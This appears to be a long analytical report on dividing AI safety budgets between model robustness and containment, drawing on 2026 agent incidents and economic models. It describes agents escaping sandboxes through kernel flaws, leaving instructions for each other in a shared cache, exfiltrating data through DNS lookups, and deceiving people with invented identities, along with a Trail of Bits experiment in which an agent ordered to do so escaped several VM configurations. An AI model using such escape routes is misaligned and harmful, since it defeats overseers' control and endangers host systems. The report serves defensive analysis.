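Some agents refused to take part, either leaving after they read the notes or acting to stop the transfer of private data. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

Refusals give less protection when agents can pool their discoveries, because a single agent that misbehaves can show the rest how. Suppose each of 300 agents independently has a 1% chance of finding and using a forbidden route. The chance that at least one does so is 95%. If better training halves each agent's chance, the overall chance falls only to 78%. To halve the overall chance, training would have to cut each agent's chance to about 0.2%. Closing the shared channel would keep the other 299 agents from learning the route from the first, though it wouldn't stop the first from using it.

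The cryptographer Matthew Green worries about that channel as well as the sandbox walls. Green (2026) notes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will propagate self-replicating prompt injections, though nobody has yet seen one in the wild. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green connects this to the OpenAI incident, where agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared package cache and changed what the recipients did. If email, Slack or shared documents replaced the package cache, and people's personal agents replaced OpenAI's, all the ingredients for a worm (a program that spreads itself from one system to the next) would be present.

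This argument weakens the case for some kinds of containment more than others. Isolating agents from each other more strongly doesn't help if they all read the same inbox, and an agent that handles email needs an inbox. Training models to resist instructions in messages would help, and so would separating instructions from data, as multi-CaMeL does. OpenAI is trying the training approach, with exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

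### One agent against four versions of a barrier

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much each improvement in containment helps. An engineer at the security firm told an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from an ordinary virtual machine, and strengthened the setup each time the agent escaped.

| Containment | Result | What the agent exploited |
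|---|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine, host missing some updates | Host crashed after about an hour | One publicly known flaw |
| The same, with all the updates its version of Linux offered | Escape | A known flaw, plus one whose fix nobody had labelled as a security matter |
| Virtual machine software rebuilt from the newest code, with few features | Escape | Three unknown flaws, plus one whose fix hadn't reached the host |
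| Firecracker, which its designers built for security with few points of attack | Host crashed, but no escape | Flaws in the host's kernel that newer versions had fixed |

The firm counts the first result as an escape because the agent had built a nearly working attack, and the engineer had no doubt it would have succeeded with more revision.

Updating and rebuilding made the agent work harder but did not stop it. Only the change to a different kind of virtual machine prevented an escape, so a developer that paid for just the first two would have gained almost nothing against this agent. Because the returns started near zero and then jumped, a developer buying one improvement at a time would have abandoned containment after the first purchase. A developer that suspects a barrier works this way should compare whole packages of improvements.

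The security technologist Bruce Schneier publicised the result in September. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) wrote of the idea, "It won't work." Several readers replied that virtual machines were never meant to be sandboxes, and that people use them that way because they look like sandboxes. Given the experiment, the earlier advice to reuse standard isolation components should apply only to those designed to confine hostile programs.

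Some simple controls did hold. The agent found a flaw in the code that draws the virtual machine's display, but couldn't use it because the machine was running without a display. A restriction on which files a program may open blocked another route. One commenter on Schneier's post reported that a maintainer of the virtual machine software wanted to retire one of the flawed features, since only Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 had ever needed it. Deleting a feature like that doesn't affect most users and prevents any future model from exploiting its code.

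The experiment has limits as a guide to everyday risk. The engineer told the agent to escape, so the results show its ability but not how often an agent would try unprompted. The host's protections against hardware flaws were turned off, although the agent didn't need those flaws. Each setup was also tested only once, and a barrier that fails 95% of the time would still survive a single attempt one time in twenty. The engineer thought the agent might have escaped from Firecracker given more time.

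### What the escapes say about returns

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a split over what causes these incidents. AI safety researchers have mostly blamed a failure of alignment, the effort to make models pursue what their developers intend, and many expect the problem to grow as agents learn to hide their reasoning. Security practitioners have mostly blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar (2026) agrees with the practitioners, arguing that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. The article appeared on the website of Sophos, which sells security products.

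For a developer dividing a budget, this is largely a disagreement about whether some risk will remain no matter how much the developer spends on containment. If capable agents can always find a flaw in whatever connects them to the outside world, further spending will stop helping at some point, and that point may come sooner with each generation of models. If known methods would have removed the flaws, containment can still be improved cheaply.

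The incidents reveal plenty of easy improvements that required no new research. OpenAI gave many separate workloads the same credential for the package service, and its staff traced suspicious activity to a test but let the test continue. Green criticises the company for rebuilding the service without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. On 19 July, agents used a public kernel flaw to take over the machine the service ran on. Anthropic could have checked its partner's network connections before the tests began.

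Other evidence suggests that some risk of escape remains even with good containment. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents still escaped by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Trail of Bits' agent found unknown flaws in software that many people had examined. Agents can also get around a sandbox by manipulating people, which no proof about the sandbox rules out. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes a test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents deceived people using invented human identities.

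OpenAI had further trouble after it strengthened its systems. According to Green, the company paused training of its latest internal model in late September after an agent used the internet's address-lookup system to contact an outside chatbot. Security engineers have known for years that address lookups can carry hidden data, so this looks like another neglected precaution. But if a company has neglected many precautions and discovers them one incident at a time, its rate of containment failures can seem to have a minimum that it can't get below.

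Kapoor and Narayanan side mainly with the security practitioners. They judge that further investment in control is more likely to be effective than further investment in alignment, because known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and companies weren't using them. They also say that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem. Their argument concerns marginal returns, so it applies directly to how to divide spending, but it should weaken as companies adopt the known methods. It also supports spending on more than containment, since control usually includes monitoring by other models, which this report counts as part of the model layer.

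An expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) drew a different lesson, that even the leading companies can't guarantee a model's alignment in all scenarios. That is a good reason not to rely on the model layer alone, and the 2026 escapes are an equally good reason not to rely only on a sandbox. OpenAI's report concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and it recommends several independent controls for each security objective.

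The company has spent money on both isolation and removal. It first moved all the affected research workloads into small, purpose-built virtual machines and blocked their outgoing traffic. It then removed the package service from that environment. The removal won't have to be redone when the next model arrives, as the isolation might. More capable agents are therefore a reason to shift containment spending towards removal, as far as the agents' work allows.

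So far the agents have also remained within reach of the people responsible for them. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes breaking into systems and breaking out of them, which have both happened, from full escape, which remains hypothetical. If full escape became possible, it would raise *D* enormously and therefore increase the total budget. It would change the split only if one layer were better at preventing escape.

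### When both sides search faster

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find flaws. Trail of Bits ran its experiment as part of a project to help open-source maintainers, and reported the previously unknown flaws so they could be fixed. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, where an attacker and a defender race to find the same flaw, the gains to each side can cancel out. The chance of compromise is 1 − √(*mμ*/*θ*), where *m* is the defender's rate of discovery and *θ* is proportional to the attacker's search productivity, so multiplying both *m* and *θ* by ten leaves the chance unchanged.

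That result assumes that the defender fixes a flaw as soon as it finds one. Two of the flaws in Trail of Bits' experiment already had fixes that hadn't reached the engineer's version of Linux, which favours stability over quick updates. Suppose the defender's three months in the earlier example were two months to find a flaw and one to install the fix, and better models then let both sides search ten times faster. The defender now finds the flaw in about six days but still takes a month to install the fix, so *m* rises from 4 to only 10 while *θ* rises from 100 to 1,000. If we treat the two steps as a single average delay, the chance of compromise rises from 40% to 70%.

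From there, doubling the search speed again would reduce the chance only to 69%. Halving the installation time would reduce it to 61%, and installing fixes ten times faster than before would bring it back to 40%. As models improve, a developer may gain more from installing fixes faster than from finding more flaws. Trail of Bits likewise now considers a Linux distribution with rapid updates a requirement for anyone running capable agents.

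### Measuring which returns fall faster

To find out which layer holds up, a developer would have to test each one at different levels of spending and repeat the tests with every new generation of models. Counting escapes, or successful attacks, can't settle the question. The figures below are invented. Each cell shows a failure rate before and after spending another $1 million, and the share of failures that the extra spending removed.

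| Layer | Last year's models | This year's models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4% to 2% (50% removed) | 2% to 1.2% (40% removed) |
| Containment | 20% to 8% (60% removed) | 30% to 21% (30% removed) |

Returns on additional safety spending have fallen for both the model and containment, but much faster for containment. Although containment now fails far more often, the next million should go to the model instead of containment, which was the better choice last year.

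Tests of the model layer should use attacks written with help from the newest available models. They should also record how often an agent tries to leave its sandbox without being asked, with the production safeguards on and off. OpenAI's new test of its models' tendency to attack infrastructure is a step toward this. To test containment, testers should order an agent running on the newest model to escape, as in Trail of Bits' experiment, because waiting for it to misbehave on its own would produce too few attempts.

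Each containment test needs many runs. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in ten succeeds, a developer needs 29 attempts without an escape. The developer should also record how long each escape took and how much computing power the agent used. An improvement that raises the escape time from one hour to twelve is useful, particularly if the developer limits how long agents may run and gives each one a fresh environment. A count of escapes would not show that improvement.

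Testers should also classify the flaws behind each escape. Trail of Bits' agent needed one known flaw to escape the weakest setup and three unknown ones to escape the rebuilt virtual machine. As long as most escapes depend on known flaws, open connections and excessive permissions, containment can still be improved easily. If agents keep escaping from systems with none of those faults, and find another unknown flaw after each repair, containment is approaching the limit of what it can do against that generation of models.

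## How the split changes with the deployment and with who pays

The rule for the split covered a single deployment whose owner pays for both the model's robustness and the containment around it. In practice, a developer trains one model for many products, and each product needs its own containment. Many of those products belong to other companies.

### One model in many deployments

Suppose *N* similar deployments share a model. The developer spends *x* on the model and *y* on containment in each deployment, and *L* is the loss in each one if both layers fail. The total cost, including the losses that remain, is

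*x* + *Ny* + *NL* × *p*(*x*) × *q*(*y*)

The next dollar spent on the model saves *NL* × −*p*′(*x*) × *q*(*y*), because it reduces losses in every deployment. The next dollar spent on containment in one deployment saves *L* × *p*(*x*) × −*q*′(*y*), which doesn't contain *N*. At the best level of spending, both savings equal one dollar. For Class I curves, this multiplies the earlier rule by *N*:

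(*x* + 1/*a*) / (*y* + 1/*b*) = *N* × *α* / *β*

The table uses the worked example's curves (*a* = *b* = 1, *α* = 1, *β* = 2) and assumes an expected loss of 1,024 units in each deployment before any spending.

| Deployments | Spending on the model | Containment in each deployment | Model's share of all spending | Loss left in each deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 30% | 4 |
| 10 | 21.5 | 3.5 | 38% | 2.2 |
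| 100 | 125.5 | 1.5 | 45% | 1.3 |

With a hundred deployments, the developer spends about 42 times as much on the model as with one. The model's share of total spending rises only from 30% to 45%, because the developer now pays for containment a hundred times. Each deployment needs less containment, since a better model leaves less to stop.

A developer whose total budget doesn't grow with its business should spend a larger share of it on the model. If it has 10 units in total, the model should get 3 with one deployment, 6 with ten, and all 10 with 22 or more.

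The division between shared and separate costs doesn't follow the two layers exactly. A classifier costs money every time it runs, so part of the model layer's cost grows with use. Some containment can be shared between products. If ten products use the same gateway software, fixing a flaw in it helps all ten, and the developer should count the repair as part of *x*. Standardising containment makes it cheaper, but one flaw can then expose every product at once.

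### Who spends too little

When the deployments belong to other companies, no single company makes the whole decision. Suppose each customer in the table's ten deployments bears its own losses and pays for its own containment. The model's maker bears none of the losses, but it can charge more for a safer model and so recover part of what its customers save. If the maker and its customers all decide at the same time, spending depends on the share of those savings that the maker recovers.

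| Share of the savings the maker recovers | Spending on the model | Containment in each deployment | Total cost, including losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21.5 | 3.5 | 79 |
| Half | 12.4 | 4.3 | 83 |
| A tenth | 3 | 7 | 113 |
| None | 0 | 11.7 | 180 |

The maker underspends on robustness, and its customers make up some of the difference with containment they wouldn't otherwise need. The waste is small if the maker recovers half of the savings, but the total cost more than doubles if it recovers nothing. A customer could pay the maker for a better model, but would get only a tenth of the benefit.

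### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) distinguishes three ways a computer system's reliability can depend on the work of several people, and illustrates them with city walls. In the total-effort case, reliability depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when many builders strengthen one wall. In the weakest-link case, it depends on whoever does least, as when attackers cross a wall at its lowest point. In the best-shot case, it depends on whoever does most, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

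A model and its containment can combine as a total-effort, weakest-link or best-shot system. If the layers fail independently and have exponential returns, the loss depends on *ax* + *by*, so total effort matters. If an attacker can either deceive the model into making a permitted payment or exploit a software flaw that bypasses the model, the easier route decides the outcome, so the system is weakest-link. If one layer stops only attacks that the other would also stop, only the better layer matters, so the system is best-shot.

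A small example shows whether a model's maker or the company deploying it does the safety work. Suppose the probability of failure is *e*^(−*F*), where *F* is the total, lowest or highest of their efforts, depending on the case. A failure costs the maker 20 and the deployer 80. A unit of effort costs the maker 0.5 and the deployer 1.

| Case | If each decides alone | Best for the two together |
|---|---|---|
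| Total effort | Maker 0, deployer 4.4; fails 1.25% of the time | Maker 5.3, deployer 0; fails 0.5% |
| Weakest link | 3.7 each; fails 2.5% | 4.2 each; fails 1.5% |
| Best shot | Same as total effort | Same as total effort |

When safety depends on the two parties' total effort, the one with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. Here that is the deployer because it has more to lose, although the maker could do the same work for half the price. The best plan would reduce failures by 60% and cost 40% less. When safety depends on whichever party does less, the maker stops at 3.7, and the deployer gains nothing by going further. Both could also settle below 3.7, since neither benefits from doing more than the other.

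Cheng (2005) showed in *Redundancy and Reliability* that free riding can make a system with more redundancy less reliable than one with less.

A model's maker usually acts first, and its customers choose their containment after seeing the model. Varian found that when reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort, acting in sequence rather than at the same time never improves reliability and sometimes reduces it. A maker that cares more about safety than its customers might do all the work if everyone decided at once. If it goes first, it can leave the work to them, knowing that they will have to protect themselves.

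Adding more companies widens the gap between the effort they make and the best amount for the group. Suppose ten identical companies share a model whose safety depends on their total effort. Each loses 100 if the model fails, and a unit of effort costs 1. If each company considers only its own losses, they provide 4.6 units in total, the same as a single company would, and the model fails 1% of the time. The best amount is 6.9 units, which would reduce failures to 0.1%. Identical companies have no such gap when safety depends on the least careful company, but real companies differ, and each additional one makes it more likely that at least one is careless. A self-spreading attack among personal agents would work like this, because it could start from a single poorly protected agent.

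The two situations also call for different liability rules. With total effort, Varian recommends making the party that can prevent failures most cheaply pay for everyone else's losses. That doesn't work for a weakest link, because a company that expects full compensation has no reason to do its part. Courts would have to set a standard of care for each party and make whoever falls short pay. A maker could then be liable for a model that fails basic injection tests, and a deployer for giving an agent an administrator's password.

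### The maker and the company that adapts the model

Many companies train a general model further before they use it, for example to make a medical screening tool. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a maker that brings a product to some level of safety and a specialist that can raise that level. Each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds. The two share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety.

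The table shows their example with all the cost and revenue constants set to 1 and the revenue divided equally.

| Legal minimum | Maker adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the maker, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

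Requiring the specialist to reach a minimum safety level of 0.49 lowers safety slightly below the 0.50 the companies would have reached without the rule. The maker can stop investing, because the specialist must now reach 0.49 alone and can still make a tiny profit. Nearly all the profit goes to the maker. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist backfires like this in every version of their single-attribute game where both companies receive part of the revenue.

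Requirements on both companies double the level of safety and make both better off. The companies couldn't have reached that result by a promise alone, because once the maker had raised safety to 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by stopping at 0.75.

Tsoy (2026, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*) studied one provider that sells a model to several competing firms. The firms bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, and both sides can pay for more safety training. When the provider improves the model through training, the firms reduce their own training by the same amount, so the total never falls. The provider's return grows with the number of firms it serves, and with enough of them it may do all the training.

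The provider may still do too little safety work, because its fees capture only part of the benefit. The shortfall depends on its bargaining power and on how well its data suits the firms' work. In one version of Tsoy's model, the firms pay fixed subscriptions, the provider has half the bargaining power, and n units of its data are worth only √n units of the firms' own. As long as the firms also do some training themselves, the provider then collects about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profit. The firms, however, tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because they compete with one another.

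Weak rules don't backfire in Tsoy's model. A safety minimum for the firms never reduces anyone's investment, though a very strict one may lead them to stop using the AI model. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Neither paper tests its assumptions on real companies, and Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so a regulator can't yet tell which result to expect.

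Both papers also deal with training, where each company's spending adds to the same level of safety. If the adapting company spends on containment instead, it still cuts back when the model improves. In the worked example, 3 units are spent on the model and 7 on containment. If the maker halves the model's failure rate, the deployer's best spending on containment falls to about 5.3 units, and the remaining loss falls by 21% instead of the 50% it would fall if containment spending stayed at 7. Cutting back is sensible for the deployer because it saves money, but it leaves the public with less protection.

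Companies have even less incentive to fund measures that help the whole industry recover from a failure. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect plans for responding together when prevention fails. The company that prepares bears the cost, while the benefits spread across other developers, cloud providers and the public. Mengesha proposes a public registry where each party would file in advance what it would do in a given emergency. In the loss equation, such plans lower *D*, the damage from a breach, for many companies at once.

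### Models with open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. A user who has the weights can train the model further so that it stops refusing. Classifiers are even easier to remove, because the user doesn't have to run them.

How much this matters depends on where the harm comes from. A company that uses an open model to answer its email wants the model to resist prompt injection and has no reason to remove that resistance, so the maker's spending protects it just as it would with a closed model. A user who wants help with a weapon, however, has a strong motive to strip out the refusals. If that user is determined, the model layer's failure rate stays near 100%, and more spending on refusals does little to lower it.

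A failure rate that stays high despite robustness training is normally a reason to spend more on containment, but the person misusing an open model also controls the computer it runs on. A cloud company that rents out the computer can enforce some limits, but nobody can enforce any on a private machine. For this risk, the maker's spending is most useful before release. The maker can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or test what the model can do without its refusals and withhold the weights if the result is bad.

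Open weights also change who pays for safety. In Tsoy's analysis, the provider recovers part of its safety spending through access fees, but a company that gives its model away charges no such fees. Tsoy leaves open-weight models to future work. The company can't recall old copies either, so a later improvement in resistance protects only users who download it.

### Three deployments

The split varies between products mostly with the exponents *α* and *β*, which measure how well the returns on the model and on containment hold up as spending grows. The values below are assumptions chosen to reflect the evidence on each kind of deployment. The budget is 10 units, and *a* = *b* = 1.

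| Deployment | *α* | *β* | Best split (model / containment) | Loss left by the best split | Loss left by an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 2 | 0.5 | 8.6 / 1.4 | 1/143 | 1/88 |
| Coding agent on a developer's machine | 1 | 1 | 5 / 5 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| Cyber-capable model, tested with safeguards off | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 / 9.9 | 1/121 | 1/52 |

A chat assistant does most of its harm through its text, which a sandbox can't block. *α* is high because a developer can keep improving refusals and classifiers by adding protection against each new jailbreak. Containment still helps, for instance by limiting how many attempts one account can make, so *β* is low but not zero. An *α* of 2 may be too high, since adaptive attackers have broken most of the published defences that researchers have tested against them.

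The coding agent is the hardest case to judge. Training and probes both helped greatly in Anthropic's tests but didn't stop the stronger attacker, and a sandbox can't block the access that the agent needs to edit the project and download software. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either layer, so the example gives them equal exponents.

The cyber test is different because it is meant to measure how much damage the model could do. The developer switches off the classifiers, tells the model to attack something, and needs it to try hard, so spending on refusals can't help much. *α* is above zero because a model may still avoid systems it is clearly told are off limits, and because monitors can keep running during the test. *β* is high because the escapes of 2026, including the one that reached Hugging Face, revealed many cheap improvements to containment. The smooth curve would be wrong if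 the returns came in jumps, as they did in Trail of Bits' experiment.

The next table shows how each split would change if one exponent were half as large as assumed, or half as large again.

| Deployment | As assumed | *α* halved | *α* up by half | *β* halved | *β* up by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 8.6 / 1.4 | 7 / 3 | 9.3 / 0.7 | 9.7 / 0.3 | 7.7 / 2.3 |
| Coding agent | 5 / 5 | 3 / 7 | 6.2 / 3.8 | 7 / 3 | 3.8 / 6.2 |
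| Cyber test | 0.1 / 9.9 | 0 / 10 | 0.6 / 9.4 | 1 / 9 | 0 / 10 |

The coding agent's split moves the most, and an error in either exponent changes which layer should get more. For the other two deployments, the same layer should get more in every column. Keeping the original split despite the error leaves the loss at most 9% above the minimum across the twelve cases.

Using a split meant for a different kind of deployment is far worse. If a developer ran the cyber test with the chat assistant's split, its expected loss would be 13 times higher than necessary. A company that sets one safety budget for all its work could easily make this mistake, because tests and internal research are a small part of the business and use the same model as its main product.

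These splits also assume that each deployment's budget covers the full cost of its model. Suppose the developer has already spent 8.6 units on the model for its chat assistant, and then builds the coding agent with a new budget of 10. If the earlier training were just as useful for the coding agent, only 0.7 of the new units should go to the model and 9.3 to containment. Part of the earlier work won't carry over, because resisting a user's jailbreak is a different skill from ignoring instructions in a file. But a team that builds a new product on an existing model should probably spend more than half of its own budget on containment.

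### Spending more on the riskiest actions

A developer can also spend more on some actions than on others within a single deployment. An agent may take thousands of actions a day, few of which could do serious damage. If the riskiest 0.1% of actions get safety measures that cost a hundred times the usual amount, the total cost of safety rises by only 9.9%. For each of those actions, the extra money could pay for a slower and more heavily tested model, several independent reviews, or a person with time to read the action properly.

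If the riskiest 0.1% of actions account for half of the expected loss, and the expensive measures prevent 90% of that half, the total expected loss falls by 45%. In the worked example, spending an extra 10% evenly on every action would reduce it by about 21%. Concentrating the money is better if the riskiest 0.1% account for more than about 24% of the expected loss.

Anthropic already concentrates its review of its own agents on a small share of their activity. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures, Anthropic's live monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. Later checks mark 0.1–0.2% of agent activity for further review. Automated systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people see only the roughly 50 highest-priority ones. If a closer look cost a hundred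 times as much as an ordinary check, reviewing that 0.1–0.2% would add 10–20% to the cost of checking.

The main objection is that the risk may be spread across too many actions for this to work. The coding assistant that leaked live passwords was doing a routine code review, and the theft in Anthropic's phishing exercise was hidden among ordinary steps. A long-running agent can also reach a harmful result through a series of actions that each look acceptable. Something has to decide which actions are dangerous, and a classifier will miss some. In the example above, a classifier that recognised only half of the dangerous actions would reduce the loss by about 22%, hardly more than spreading the money evenly would. Attackers who knew how the classifier worked would also try to make their actions look routine.

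A developer can answer part of this objection by redesigning the work. Companies give a few employees access to the bank account and have everyone else send them requests. An agent can work the same way, with no passwords of its own and a single gateway for payments, deletions and messages to strangers. The dangerous actions then all pass through one place, so the developer doesn't need a classifier to find them. The developer should therefore pay for containment first, because expensive checks work well only after containment has removed most of the other ways to do damage.

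Containment won't help with harm that comes from ordinary use. If a chat assistant gives slightly bad medical advice to millions of people, the harm doesn't come from a small group of replies, so the developer has to improve the model itself.

### What developers report spending

No developer appears to have published how it divides its safety spending between the model and containment. The nearest figure is for computing power at Anthropic. In September 2026, the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways for the public to follow what happens inside AI companies, including how they allocate computing. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

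That figure covers a single week, and IT之家 reports Anthropic's caution that safety research often needs much less computing than training a leading model, so the share doesn't represent its total effort. It is a particularly poor guide to containment, because engineers can spend months on a gateway without using much computing. Anthropic has said that its engineers put the most effort into containment, but it hasn't given a figure.

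Publications are another rough measure. *safety blogs* used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by whether they were about safety. *how much of ai labs research is safety* reports a clear decline in safety's share of publications at Anthropic, but notes that product teams may have begun to publish more. Counting titles would also overstate the model layer's share, because a new training method is more likely to become a paper than a corrected access rule is.

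Better figures may come from proposals to slow AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing by type of work and publish a summary. The log would show how much computing monitoring uses but not how much time engineers spend, so it wouldn't reveal a company's total spending on containment.

The largest companies probably have less skilled staff, computing power and time to spare than cash, so cash may not be what limits their safety spending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing understates Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

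Even a developer with a fixed budget may not buy the most safety for its money. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* contrasts two kinds of developer. One takes the risks seriously but faces a close competitor, so it will choose whatever reduces risk most for each unit of cost, as the rule for the split assumes. The other acts because regulators, staff or the public demand it, so it will choose whatever satisfies them most cheaply. Those groups can ask only for things they understand and can check. Redwood Research expects outsiders to find AI control, which includes monitoring and limits on what a model can do, easier to evaluate than whether a model has the right aims. Outside pressure may therefore move money towards containment even in a deployment, such as a chat assistant, where the same money would reduce risk more if spent on the model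 layer.
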